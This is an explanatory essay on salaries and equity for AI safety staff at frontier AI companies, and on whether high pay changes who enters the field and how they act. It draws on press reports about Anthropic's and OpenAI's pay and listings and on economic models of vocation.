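# High pay at frontier AI companies and the motives of people who enter AI safety work

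## The jobs, the pay and the question

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its best-paid jobs are at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies make money from their models and also employ people to find out how the models could go wrong and prevent it. A safety researcher there can earn several times what a charity, university or government would pay for similar work, even before counting company shares, which have recently made some employees very rich.

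People in AI safety disagree about the effects of high pay. Some think it attracts people who care more about their careers than about the risk. Others answer that safety employers, like any others, need to pay well to hire good people. Another worry is that people who join with sincere aims come to see things much as their employer does after some years of large share awards. Behind these views is a suspicion that safety jobs are a way into building more capable systems. Judging these claims requires knowing what the jobs are and what they pay.

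### Safety work and capabilities work

Capabilities work aims to make AI systems more able, whatever its effect on risk. One example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI trained a far larger network than it had for GPT-2, on far more text, and the resulting model could do many tasks it had not been specifically trained for.

Safety work aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The first project listed in Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is to train language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques and measure how well they do it. The results are meant to show whether a safeguard would hold against a model that works against it, but they do little for the product.

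A good deal of the work makes models both safer and more commercially valuable. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* advertises a job on a team that works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. OpenAI gives the team's goal as "safer, more capable base models". OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that trains models to understand what users are really asking for, act on it faithfully and report their own limits honestly. The team also builds the promising methods into the models OpenAI deploys. This training makes a model less dangerous and also a better product.

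The overlap between safety and capabilities research goes back to the companies' beginnings. Anthropic lists GPT-3 and research on scaling laws (how performance grows with size, data and computing power) alongside *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* among the earlier projects its team is continuing. The overlap may also grow. Zvi Mowshowitz, who analysed Anthropic's share prospectus in his newsletter thezvi, takes the core business plan to be "closing the loop", meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. One of the alignment team's listed topics is a system that speeds up alignment research, and it is hard to see how such a system could do that without also being useful for other AI research.

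Outside the companies, safety staff work for university groups, government bodies, and charities such as Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own. The UK's AI Security Institute, which describes itself as the largest of the government teams, tests models before and after release and briefs ministers. The institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 posting for its Model Transparency team, covers reproducing misaligned behaviour in open models and looking inside a model for problems that its outward behaviour does not reveal, work that would also fit at Anthropic. The institute employs former Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind staff, so some people have accepted lower pay to work there.

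### How the pay is built up

On top of salary, the companies pay bonuses to some staff and provide benefits, which at Anthropic include matching donated shares. The large sums are in equity, meaning company shares or rights to shares, whose value rises and falls with the company's.

A stock option, one of the two main forms of equity, is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Companies normally set this at the share's value on the day of the grant, so the holder gains if the share later rises in value. According to a Reuters report carried by VCCircle, the options that Anthropic staff held at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, and those granted in 2024 averaged $1.30. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83. Someone holding 10,000 of the 2024 options at the average exercise price could pay $13,000 for shares worth $830,000.

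A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee a share for free. Companies tend to switch to RSUs once their shares are expensive, because an option with an exercise price of $80 is worthless if the share falls to $60, while an RSU is still worth $60.

Employees do not own either kind of equity right away. It vests, meaning it becomes theirs on a schedule, often over four years, and someone who leaves early normally gives up the unvested part. Anthropic's RSUs require both a period of service, four years for most awards, and a stock-market listing, NDTV Profit reported from the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Until the listing, even employees who had completed the required service had no shares to sell. OpenAI used to make new staff wait six months before any equity began to vest, and has told them it will drop the rule.

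Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so companies arrange tender offers, in which a buyer (sometimes the company itself) offers to buy staff shares at a set price. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, Anthropic's 2025 offer let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20 percent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each. In the next, much bigger offer, in April 2026, holders sold about 180 million shares at $25.91, for some $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

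After a company lists, its employees can usually sell their shares only in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that the usual restriction is a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed time after the shares begin to trade. Anthropic's non-founder staff could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day and may sell up to another 35 percent after the company reports its results for 2026. Further releases follow in stages through 2027. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after the first two windows most staff will also have to use a preset trading plan. Under such a plan, the employee commits in writing to a number of shares, a price and a date, and many must then wait 60 days before the sale. The rule is meant to prevent insider trading, but it also means that a researcher who loses faith in the company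 cannot immediately sell their shares.

### Anthropic's listing and the $44 million employee

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion in its IPO. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* gives a first-day close of $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Former OpenAI staff had founded it five years earlier out of concern about AI safety.

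At the end of September, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees. Current and former employees held options on 1.77 billion shares at an average exercise price of $2.91. The paper gains on these options were $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. Restricted stock units covered another 1.03 billion shares.

NDTV Profit used these numbers to calculate an average of nearly $44 million per employee. Options and RSUs together cover about 2.8 billion shares, worth $232.5 billion at $83 each. Dividing that by 5,300 employees gives $43.9 million each. NDTV Profit warned that this is not what each employee stands to receive, but people repeat figures like this without the warning, and the average is a poor measure of anyone's pay.

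The calculation's smallest fault is ignoring the exercise price, which would take off only about $1 million per person. The RSUs are a bigger problem because they make up over a third of the total, and Anthropic's filing treats them as awards whose holders will not yet have met the service condition on 19 November. Dividing by current headcount is also wrong, since former employees hold some of the options. Leaving out shares that staff have already bought through their options and kept has the opposite effect, lowering the result. The result also changes with the share price. At the first day's closing price it is about $51 million per employee, so one day's trading raised the average by some $7 million.

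The larger problem is that the shares are unevenly distributed. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of the present staff joined after that, when the shares were already worth far more than in the early years. None of them has completed half of a four-year vesting schedule. The prospectus doesn't break down holdings by employee. Two private firms have estimated the breakdown, but Reuters could not verify either estimate. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that 598 non-founder employees will hold at least $100 million each. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested equity before tax, at a company valuation of $1.35 trillion. If all 2,800 still worked at Anthropic, about 2,500 of their colleagues would have less than $1 million vested. Even if both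 estimates are well off, a few hundred very large fortunes would still pull the average far above what a typical recent hire has.

Rank does not explain the differences in pay very well either. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrative business partner, someone to manage calendars and expense claims, at $140,000 to $190,000, and told applicants that equity would be a major part of the pay. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, thinks a very junior early employee should end up with more money than a very senior one who joined just before the listing.

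The eventual value of a person's equity is weak evidence of why they joined, because it depends heavily on when the shares were priced. Suppose Anthropic had promised a recruit $400,000 of RSUs in April 2026 and priced them at that month's tender offer. The recruit would have received about 15,400 shares, worth $1.28 million at the listing price. The same promise priced at the listing would buy about 4,800 shares, worth $400,000. People who accepted options at 52 cents could not have known that the shares would list at $83, and many probably turned down more secure pay. Someone who joined in the summer of 2026 knew quite well what a listing might bring.

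### OpenAI's average

OpenAI has not listed, and its figure is a different measure, average stock-based compensation. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put this at $1.5 million for 2025 across roughly 4,000 employees, the highest of any major technology start-up in recent history. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, drawing on the same Journal report, cites a comparison by the pay-data firm Equilar showing that this was about 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before each listed.

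Stock-based compensation is the value of equity that a company records as a cost in one year, whereas Anthropic's $44 million is accumulated equity valued at the current price. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that Anthropic pays thirty times as much. On the accounting measure, Anthropic's cost for 2025 was $1.2 billion. Its headcount that September was around 2,000, estimated from the growth it has disclosed, which puts the cost at about $600,000 per employee. This figure is too low, because Anthropic had not begun to record any cost for its RSUs while its listing was uncertain.

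OpenAI's British subsidiary must file accounts, which give a clearer picture of pay. In 2025 it paid 110 staff £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares, about £2.3 million each, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a summary of a Guardian story. The average was £1.1 million the year before. The 2025 figure is also an average across all jobs, and the accounts do not list safety researchers separately.

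### What the postings offer

Posted salary ranges are closer to what a person considers when deciding whether to apply. Anthropic's alignment science page showed $315,000 to $340,000 for San Francisco in January 2026. By 6 March the range in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), as reposted on an investor's job board, was $350,000 to $500,000. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) lists £250,000 to £270,000 for the same work. OpenAI was offering $380,000 to $500,000 in August for a researcher in robustness and safety training, and its *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026), also from an investor's board, lists $295,000 to $445,000. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), a charity and Britain's national institute for data science and AI, sought an AI security engineer on a fixed-term contract at about £45,000 to £51,000.

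| Employer | Role and place | Posted salary | Date | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science, San Francisco | $315,000–$340,000 | January 2026 | Extra, amount not posted |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 | 6 March 2026 | Extra, amount not posted |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, London | £250,000–£270,000 | 23 February 2026 | Extra, amount not posted |
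| OpenAI | Misalignment research, San Francisco | $295,000–$445,000 | 29 April 2026 | Extra, amount not posted |
| OpenAI | Robustness and safety training, San Francisco | $380,000–$500,000 | August 2026 | Extra, amount not posted |
| AI Security Institute | Model transparency, London | £85,000–£95,000 expected; £105,000–£115,000 for exceptional candidates | Closed 7 June 2026 | None |
| Alan Turing Institute | AI security engineer, London | £45,505–£51,241 | 14 August 2026 | None |

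All the company ranges exclude equity, which may be the larger part of the pay, judging by OpenAI's British accounts. The London rows are the fairest comparison because they share a currency and a city. Anthropic's salary there is close to three times what the AI Security Institute expects to pay and more than five times the Turing Institute's. The top of the AI Security Institute's whole scale, £145,000, is more than £100,000 below the bottom of Anthropic's range. The AI Security Institute also contributes 28.97 percent to a pension, but only on base salary, which is £44,195 of the total at the expected grade, so the contribution is about £12,800.

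The jobs do not match exactly. Anthropic asks for significant engineering experience, while the AI Security Institute is open to a range of levels. The Turing Institute's pay is similar to a British university's and is a poor guide to pay at charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the gap may well be narrower. Senior company jobs pay even more. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, to lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 plus equity.

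The government institute's job posting is aimed at people who value the purpose of a job enough to accept lower pay for it. The first heading under its benefits is "Impact you couldn't have anywhere else", and the institute promises freedom to follow research ideas "without product pressure".

### Three questions

Executives at frontier AI companies have wondered about the motives of the people they compete to hire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contrasted missionaries with mercenaries in a 2025 memo to staff, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has also expressed concern about new hires. Altman's contrast combines questions that need different evidence.

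One question is who enters the field. Pay has a selection effect when it changes who applies, who accepts and whom the employer hires. Measuring that effect requires knowing what the same people would have done at a lower salary, which depends on their outside offer, the pay they could get in the best other job open to them. In 2025 Meta was offering senior AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A researcher who could have had one of those and chose an alignment team at $400,000 plus shares gave up money. For a new graduate whose alternative is the Turing Institute, the same job pays far more. The companies' hiring criteria leave room for both kinds of applicant. Anthropic includes caring about the impacts of AI in its description of a good candidate, while OpenAI tells applicants to its agent safety team, "You don't need prior safety or alignment experience".

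Another question is whether pay changes people after they are hired, whatever their reasons for joining. Someone who would have taken the job for £50,000 might, four years later, have most of her savings in the employer's shares and have become less willing to believe bad news about its products. Evidence on applicants cannot settle whether this happens, because the claim is about the same person at two different times.

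Drift is the gradual move from safety work, or from the aims that led to it, towards capabilities work or the employer's commercial aims. Pay is not necessarily the cause. The limited public record suggests that the two kinds of work pay similar salaries within a company. Finance.ua, relaying Business Insider's analysis of US visa filings, gives base pay of about $113,000 to $500,000 for Anthropic's reinforcement learning researchers, who train models by rewarding good results. The top of that range matches the top of the range in the alignment job posting from March. The filings leave out equity, and they include two staff with base salaries above $1 million whose duties are not described. The large gap in pay is between the companies and everyone else. If money moves people into capabilities work, it may do so mostly by drawing them to the companies, where they can then change teams without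 losing pay.

A researcher might join an alignment team and, three years later, be making models better at writing code. He may have wanted that job from the start and used the safety post to get it. He may have changed his mind, and his shares may or may not have influenced him. His manager may have moved him. Or he may sincerely believe that the new work is safety work, which would be a defensible view on a team like OpenAI's Pretraining Safety. These cases look the same from outside, and a simple count of people who changed teams would not distinguish them.

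## Missionaries and mercenaries in the companies' own words

The contrast in Altman's 2025 memo comes from venture capital. John Doerr, a partner at Kleiner Perkins, which backed Netscape and Amazon, used it in a speech at a San Francisco conference on 31 March 2000. Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of the business school that organised the event, published an account of the speech. Doerr thought that missionaries, who wanted to build a lasting company, led the truly great ventures, while mercenaries wanted to sell up quickly. He may have used the contrast earlier. 25iq's *A Half Dozen Reasons Why Venture Capitalists Prefer Missionaries to Mercenaries* (2016) cites an unnamed investor who remembered hearing the phrase from him at a conference in 1998.

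Doerr's list of differences was mostly about how founders behave. Mercenaries sprint, watch their competitors and boss their teams like wolf packs, while missionaries run a marathon, watch their customers and coach. Money came last, and he allowed that missionaries recognise its importance. A reader of the Venture Hacks blog pointed out that a slide he showed at Stanford has "(& money)" in small type next to the missionary's wish to make meaning. But in a Stanford talk transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Mercenaries and Missionaries* (2005), he told students to find a mission they would take on "even if no one paid you anything for it". That is a much stricter standard, since a founder could match every item on the list and still be unwilling to work unpaid.

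Doerr also told the students that people who start a company for the money will fail. Andy Rachleff, another investor, made a milder claim, quoted by 25iq, that mercenaries end up with middling outcomes because they rarely have the patience for a really big one. 25iq's example of a missionary is Mark Zuckerberg, who at 22 turned down Yahoo's $1 billion offer for Facebook, though he owned a quarter of the company. Investors like such founders partly because they hold out for more.

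A later version of the saying, also credited to Doerr, calls for "teams of missionaries, not teams of mercenaries". Investing 101's *Founder Ideology* treats it as Silicon Valley lore. Applying the words to a whole team changes their meaning, because founders choose the company's purpose and own a large part of the company. Most employees do neither, and other employers compete to hire the good ones. For an employee, being a missionary may just mean not leaving for a rival, rather than refusing to sell the company early as a missionary founder would.

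### Altman's memo

In June 2025 Zuckerberg was hiring for Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new unit meant to build AI that exceeds human intelligence. He announced the first recruits on 30 June. In *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google, one from Anthropic and one from the start-up Sesame.

Altman replied in a message to all OpenAI staff, which Wired obtained and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* quotes at length. He called Meta's behaviour "somewhat distasteful" and wrote that the company had failed to hire OpenAI's top people and had gone "quite far down their list". He said he was proud of how mission-oriented the industry was, though there would always be some mercenaries, and that "missionaries will beat mercenaries".

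Altman's account of whom Meta had hired was generous to OpenAI. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg's AI recruitment drive*, lists a co-creator of OpenAI's o-series models among the recruits, along with former heads of its post-training, perception and synthetic data groups. These were important staff, though Altman may have rated others higher. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later said that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports, according to Fortune (2025).

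The memo also appealed to money. Altman told staff that OpenAI was reviewing pay across the whole research organisation and that its shares had "much, much more upside" than Meta's. Jackson (2025) remarked in *Sam Altman Slams Meta's Hiring Tactics as 'Distasteful,' Says OpenAI Remains Mission-Driven* that cash apparently counted as mercenary when Meta offered it but as part of the mission when OpenAI did. OpenAI then started to raise pay, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Altman could not know whether a researcher who read the memo and stayed was moved by the mission, the shares or the coming pay rise.

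### How much Meta offered

Altman had publicized Meta's offers in mid-June on his brother Jack's podcast, *Uncapped*, where he described "like $100M signing bonuses, more than that comp per year", by Siegler's transcription. On 26 June Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told a staff meeting that Altman was "being dishonest", according to a leak reported in *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* (Shibu, 2025). Bosworth objected to the idea that Meta made such offers to everyone, and he said that the money was "not [a] sign-on bonus" but a mix of different things. He confirmed that a few leadership roles commanded a premium. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers whom Meta hired from OpenAI's Zurich office, said the $100 million signing bonuses were "fake news" for the three of them, but his denial did not cover their total pay.

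The press reports mostly describe total pay. The Wall Street Journal wrote of $100 million packages for some people. The Information described shares worth eight figures a year, plus an eight-figure cash signing bonus. Bloomberg reported a package of more than $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models. Wired's sources gave the highest figure, up to $300 million over four years.

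Altman and Bosworth could both have been describing the same offer. Shares worth $20 million a year for four years, plus $20 million in cash at the start, total $100 million without any $100 million bonus. That would not account for Altman's "more than that comp per year", though a few of the largest packages might. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, writes that some were worth over $100 million in the first year and that the shares often vested immediately. Shares that a recruit owns on the first day are effectively a signing bonus. Siegler notes that Bosworth's own pay was just under $24 million a year, or nearly $100 million over four years.

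Few people seem to have been offered such sums. The New York Times reported that Meta approached more than 45 OpenAI researchers in June, and its sources knew of at least one formal offer as high as $100 million. According to Information Age, none of the highest earners came from OpenAI. Most of the people who stayed probably turned down much less than $100 million, though the amounts are unknown.

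### Amodei's explanation of why staff stayed

On the Big Technology Podcast on 30 July 2025, the host, Alex Kantrowitz, asked Amodei whether Anthropic could compete with companies that had far more money (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). Amodei said that Meta had hired many fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, and that some of his staff would not even talk to Zuckerberg. He said Meta was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought", meaning alignment with the mission. He also suspected a selection effect, and doubted that Meta was getting the people who cared most about its mission.

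Amodei refused to match Zuckerberg's offers. Anthropic assigns each recruit a level, which fixes the pay, and does not negotiate. If Zuckerberg throws a dart and hits someone's name, Amodei said, that person should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. This argument is about fairness between colleagues and would apply equally at a company with no particular mission. He also believed that refusing had united the company, because people were at Anthropic out of true belief in the mission.

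Anthropic employees who turned down Meta also had financial reasons to stay. Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, put the company's value at the time at $61.5 billion, and Shibu (2025), in *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*, reported that it was close to raising money at $170 billion. Anyone who left for Meta would normally have given up unvested equity just as investors were about to value the company at nearly three times as much. Even a researcher who cared only about money could reasonably have turned down a good offer from Meta.

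In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he spent a third or more of his time on Anthropic's culture. In the same interview he said that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder (Fortune, 2026).

### The worry about new hires

In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported, in one sentence citing one unnamed source, that Amodei had expressed concern about new talent coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. On 24 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) repeated the claim in a story about an interview question on mission and share price, again attributing it to "a source familiar", who may have been the same person. Fore (2026) repeated it the next day in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. All three articles may therefore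 depend on one person's account of a private remark.

Neither Axios story quotes Amodei, gives the occasion, or makes clear which new hires he had in mind. Fore counted about 90 open sales jobs at Anthropic that August and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. Worrying about the motives of salespeople is different from worrying about the motives of people who test whether the models are dangerous. Well over half of the company's staff had joined since the end of 2024.

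The story drew a lot of mockery. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* collected replies such as "Local man discovers economy". Gergely Orosz, an engineer, pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI company, including OpenAI, which made the complaint strange. The two companies' published figures don't show which pays more, but Anthropic is clearly among the highest payers.

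The worry can still be reasonable, because a company competing with OpenAI and Meta may have to pay this much even if its chief executive dislikes some of what the pay attracts. In another reply in The Next Web's article, a developer argued that nobody can really test conviction while the cheques are this large. That argument is harder to answer, because believers and careerists would both accept $400,000 plus shares, and Amodei would need some other way to tell them apart.

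### Three questions in one word

"Missionary" can describe why someone joined, how much pay they would give up, or what they would do if the job's purpose conflicted with their own financial interests. Doerr touched on the first two in his talks. A person can be a missionary in one of these senses but not in another.

A hypothetical engineer, Leila, joins Anthropic's alignment team in 2026. She applied because she has worried about AI since university, but she also has a mortgage and supports her parents, and would have turned the job down at half the salary. Her reasons for applying make her a missionary, though by Doerr's standard of "even if no one paid you" she is a mercenary. Two years later, a safeguard she built fails a test. She reports the failure the same afternoon, although doing so will delay a release and may lower the share price just before she is allowed to sell her shares.

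Now suppose that in those two years Leila has become convinced that the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead. She decides that the test was badly designed and says nothing, and the release goes out on time. Her reason for joining and the salary she needs are the same as before. An interviewer who had learned both in 2026 could not have predicted whether she would stay silent.

The 2025 offers are evidence only of how much pay people would give up, and they are weak evidence even of that. In The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*, an industry source says that at least a few hundred top researchers are "post-money", meaning that they could already retire. Such a person would feel the loss of another fortune much less than Leila would feel a modest pay cut. Meta's offers also didn't require anyone to choose between money and safety. The recruits may have seen no loss of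 purpose in moving, since Zuckerberg had told staff that Meta was "uniquely positioned" to deliver superintelligence.

People can also leave a company on principle. Amodei himself left OpenAI partly because he thought it was not focusing enough on safety, so he would not count as a missionary if the test were whether someone stays.

Real conflicts between purpose and money are hard to identify, even for a whole company. Axios cites two decisions by Anthropic. The company refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, which cost it government contracts, and it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyber operations. But after the dispute with the military, Anthropic's Claude app reached number one in the US app stores, and Axios could not establish that either decision had reduced overall revenue.

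### What the mission is

OpenAI and Anthropic each present themselves as missionaries while raising pay. Altman did both in one memo. Anthropic says on its careers page that the mission "is what we're all here for", and the salaries it advertised for alignment researchers rose sharply in the first months of 2026. The companies may be sincere, since people who believe in a mission may well think it worth paying for. But employers also benefit when staff feel that leaving for better pay would be a betrayal.

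The missions are often about building advanced AI. Altman told his staff that OpenAI cared about "building AGI in a good way". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at most kinds of work. He called this "our top thing" and wrote that other companies treated it as a means to something else. Anthropic describes its purpose as the long-term benefit of humanity and puts more emphasis on safety, yet Shibu summarised the mission that had kept its staff from leaving as "creating cutting-edge AI". Those are a reporter's words, but Amodei's interview with Kantrowitz could be read that way. He said that Anthropic needed a high density of talent to invent the new techniques that go into each model, and that its talent let it do for $100 million what others did for a billion.

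Someone who has only worked on capabilities can fully believe in either mission. If Leila moved from alignment to a capabilities team, her chief executive could still call her a missionary.

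## The case that high pay attracts the wrong people

Charities argued about people who come for the money long before Axios attributed that worry to Amodei. Much of the argument in AI safety comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. When new donations let the movement's charities raise salaries, some members objected that higher pay would attract people who cared less about the work.

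They agreed that a salary should cover what employees and their families need, but they were troubled by charities regularly paying $150,000 or more, or over 120 percent of the market rate. One of them had campaigned for two and a half years with groups such as Extinction Rebellion, earning about £800 a month, less than the British minimum wage. Campaigners often worked for so little because they thought the cause was so important. The same person suggested that charities pay up to 80 percent of what a company would, with the percentage falling as salaries rise, so that someone who could earn $200,000 at a company might get $120,000. On this view, $400,000 seemed excessive even for someone who could earn $500,000 elsewhere. Anthropic's posted salary range for alignment researchers goes above $400,000 before equity.

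The argument rests on the assumption that people with strong altruistic motives would accept a moderate salary, because they mainly want the work to succeed. If a charity raises its salaries, the additional applicants will therefore care less on average. An interviewer can turn away someone who doesn't care about the cause, but will struggle to tell whether an applicant's commitment is seven or eight out of ten. New employees will then be a little less committed than the old ones. They make decisions that nobody checks closely, such as which question to research, and some of them hire. Since people tend to hire others like themselves, a small difference in the first year could become a large one after ten years. The charity would have abler staff who did more work, but on less useful projects.

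High pay might also put off some of the most committed people. A job that pays $400,000 will attract plenty of good candidates, so a person who wants to make as much difference as possible may decide that someone else would do it well. It is hard to say how many people reason like this.

The critics of high pay allowed that if advanced AI is coming soon, or the risk of human extinction is very high, it could be worth accepting less commitment to get the most capable people. Many who work on AI safety believe one or both of these things, so this exception may apply to the whole field. A defender of lower pay could answer that having little time makes it more important not to waste it on the wrong problems.

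### How a low wage screens applicants

Economists have a theory of why low pay might attract the right people. Heyes (2003), in *The Economics of Vocation*, asked why countries short of nurses should not just pay them more. In his model, some people have a vocation for nursing: they want to do the work itself and will do it better than their contract requires. He represents what the work is worth to them as a sum of money, v, on top of the wage, w. Someone without a vocation becomes a nurse if w is higher than what they are offered elsewhere, and someone with a vocation does so if w + v is higher.

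Let π be the fraction of candidates who have a vocation and F(x) the fraction whose outside offer is below x. The fraction of nurses with a vocation is then

πF(w + v) / [πF(w + v) + (1 − π)F(w)].

Heyes proves that this fraction falls as the wage rises, as long as the distribution of outside offers meets a technical condition called log-concavity. Both a bell curve and a uniform distribution meet it.

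The fall matters because employers in the model cannot write the extra quality into a contract. A hospital can require a nurse to give a certain number of injections, but it can't require her to give them with tender loving care. If it could, it would get good care from everyone, whatever their motives. Safety research fits this assumption quite well. A company can require a researcher to run a set of tests before a release, but it can't easily require him to keep worrying about an odd result that nobody else has noticed, or find out later that he stopped.

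### An example with 500 candidates

Suppose 500 people could do a particular safety job. A hundred of them are mission-minded and would take the job for up to $100,000 a year less than their outside offer. The other 400 care only about pay. In both groups, outside offers are spread evenly from $150,000 to $550,000.

At a wage of $200,000, a mission-minded person accepts if her outside offer is below $300,000. Offers between $150,000 and $300,000 make up 37.5 percent of the range, so on average 37.5 of the 100 mission-minded people accept. The others accept only if their outside offer is below $200,000, which is true of an eighth of them, or 50 people. Mission-minded people are therefore 43 percent of those who accept. At $400,000, 87.5 mission-minded people and 250 others accept, so the mission-minded share falls to 26 percent.

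| Wage | Mission-minded who accept | Others who accept | Mission-minded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 25 | 0 | 100% |
| $200,000 | 37.5 | 50 | 43% |
| $300,000 | 62.5 | 150 | 29% |
| $400,000 | 87.5 | 250 | 26% |
| $550,000 | 100 | 400 | 20% |

Raising pay from $200,000 to $400,000 brings in 50 more mission-minded people and 200 others, the same one-to-four ratio as among the 500 candidates. The mission-minded share falls because the lower wage had kept out seven in eight of the others but only five in eight of the mission-minded.

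Most of the fall happens at low wages. Going from $150,000 to $200,000 cuts the share from 100 percent to 43 percent, while going from $400,000 to $550,000 cuts it only from 26 percent to 20 percent. On these numbers, raising pay would lower the share much more at a charity starting from low pay than at a company that already pays $400,000. Such a company also could not do much about its staff's motives by trimming salaries.

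More than twice as many mission-minded people would accept the job at $400,000 as at $200,000. An employer that could identify them in the larger pool of applicants would gain from paying more. Heyes sets aside interviews and psychological tests in a footnote, but he accepts that raising pay would be easier if employers could tell who had a vocation.

*Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation* (Delfgaauw and Dur, 2002) models how pay affects whom a firm hires for a single post. If the firm can see how motivated its applicants are, it hires the most motivated one, and the less motivated people whom a higher wage attracts do no harm. If it can't, it has to choose at random, and a higher wage lowers the expected motivation of the person it hires. The firm's best wage is therefore lower when it can't see motivation.

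The firm can also pay too little. In a model by the economists Handy and Katz, an employer commits to a wage so low that only motivated people apply. Delfgaauw and Dur object that this requires an unlimited supply of candidates. If the supply is limited, the most motivated person may never see the advertisement and the post may stay empty. A firm that promises no minimum wage gets no applicants, because motivated people expect it to offer the least they would accept, which would not make up for the effort of applying. The supply of experienced safety researchers is limited, so an employer that relied on low pay to find motivated people could easily end up with vacancies.

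Employees who believe in the mission might save an employer money in other ways. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, found that when employees share their employer's mission, the employer has less need for strong financial incentives such as performance bonuses. They also found that such a match can make an organization more resistant to change. People who joined a safety group because they agreed with its approach may be slow to admit that the approach has failed.

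### What the job consists of

An effect attributed to pay may come from the work itself. Heyes extended his model so that nurses with a vocation get satisfaction only from time spent with patients. He concluded that hospitals should pay nurses less and give them more time with patients than standard economics would suggest.

In the example, suppose that half of the safety job turns into product work that mission-minded people don't value, so the job is worth only $50,000 to them on top of the wage. At a wage of $200,000, 25 of them accept instead of 37.5, and their share drops from 43 percent to 33 percent with no change in pay. Much of the work at frontier AI companies is useful for both safety and products, so the size of this effect would depend on how the staff see that work.

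Heyes's nurses also want to do the caring themselves. He contrasts them with people who care only about the result, who would be just as happy to become merchant bankers and pay for someone else to teach handicapped children. Effective altruism has always had members who similarly take highly paid jobs to give the money away. Such a person may want AI to be safe as much as anyone does, yet have no reason to accept a low salary if somebody equally good would take the job instead, so in the model she would be among the 400 others.

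### When the theory fails

Whether the share falls as pay rises depends on how outside offers are spread. Suppose half of the offers in each group lie between $150,000 and $200,000, from charities and universities, and half between $500,000 and $550,000, from technology companies. This spread does not meet Heyes's condition. At a wage of $300,000, 50 mission-minded people and 200 others accept, so the mission-minded share is 20 percent. At $450,000, all 100 mission-minded people accept but still only 200 others, so the share rises to 33 percent. The pay gap between the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic suggests that real offers may be closer to this spread than to an even one. A wage of $150,000 would still give the highest share, because only 50 mission-minded people would accept, but it would attract nobody with an offer from a technology company.

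People also accept low pay for reasons that have little to do with a mission. Delfgaauw and Dur (2004), in *Incentives and Workers' Motivation in the Public Sector*, modelled government jobs in which nobody can check how hard people work. In their model, these jobs attract both dedicated and lazy people, and the lazy may crowd out the dedicated.

The evidence for this is modest. Delfgaauw and Dur used a survey of people who had left Wisconsin high schools in 1957. Of the 596 whose first job was in the private sector and whose last was in the public sector, 50 percent agreed that they were lazy at times, compared with 40 percent of the 293 who had moved the other way. Among people who began and ended in the same sector, the figure was 46 percent for both sectors. These are people's own descriptions of themselves, decades after their first jobs. Few people would take up safety research for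 an easy life. But a poorly paid research post can offer freedom, interesting puzzles and a good reputation, and an applicant who wants those things may be as willing to take a pay cut as one who is worried about AI.

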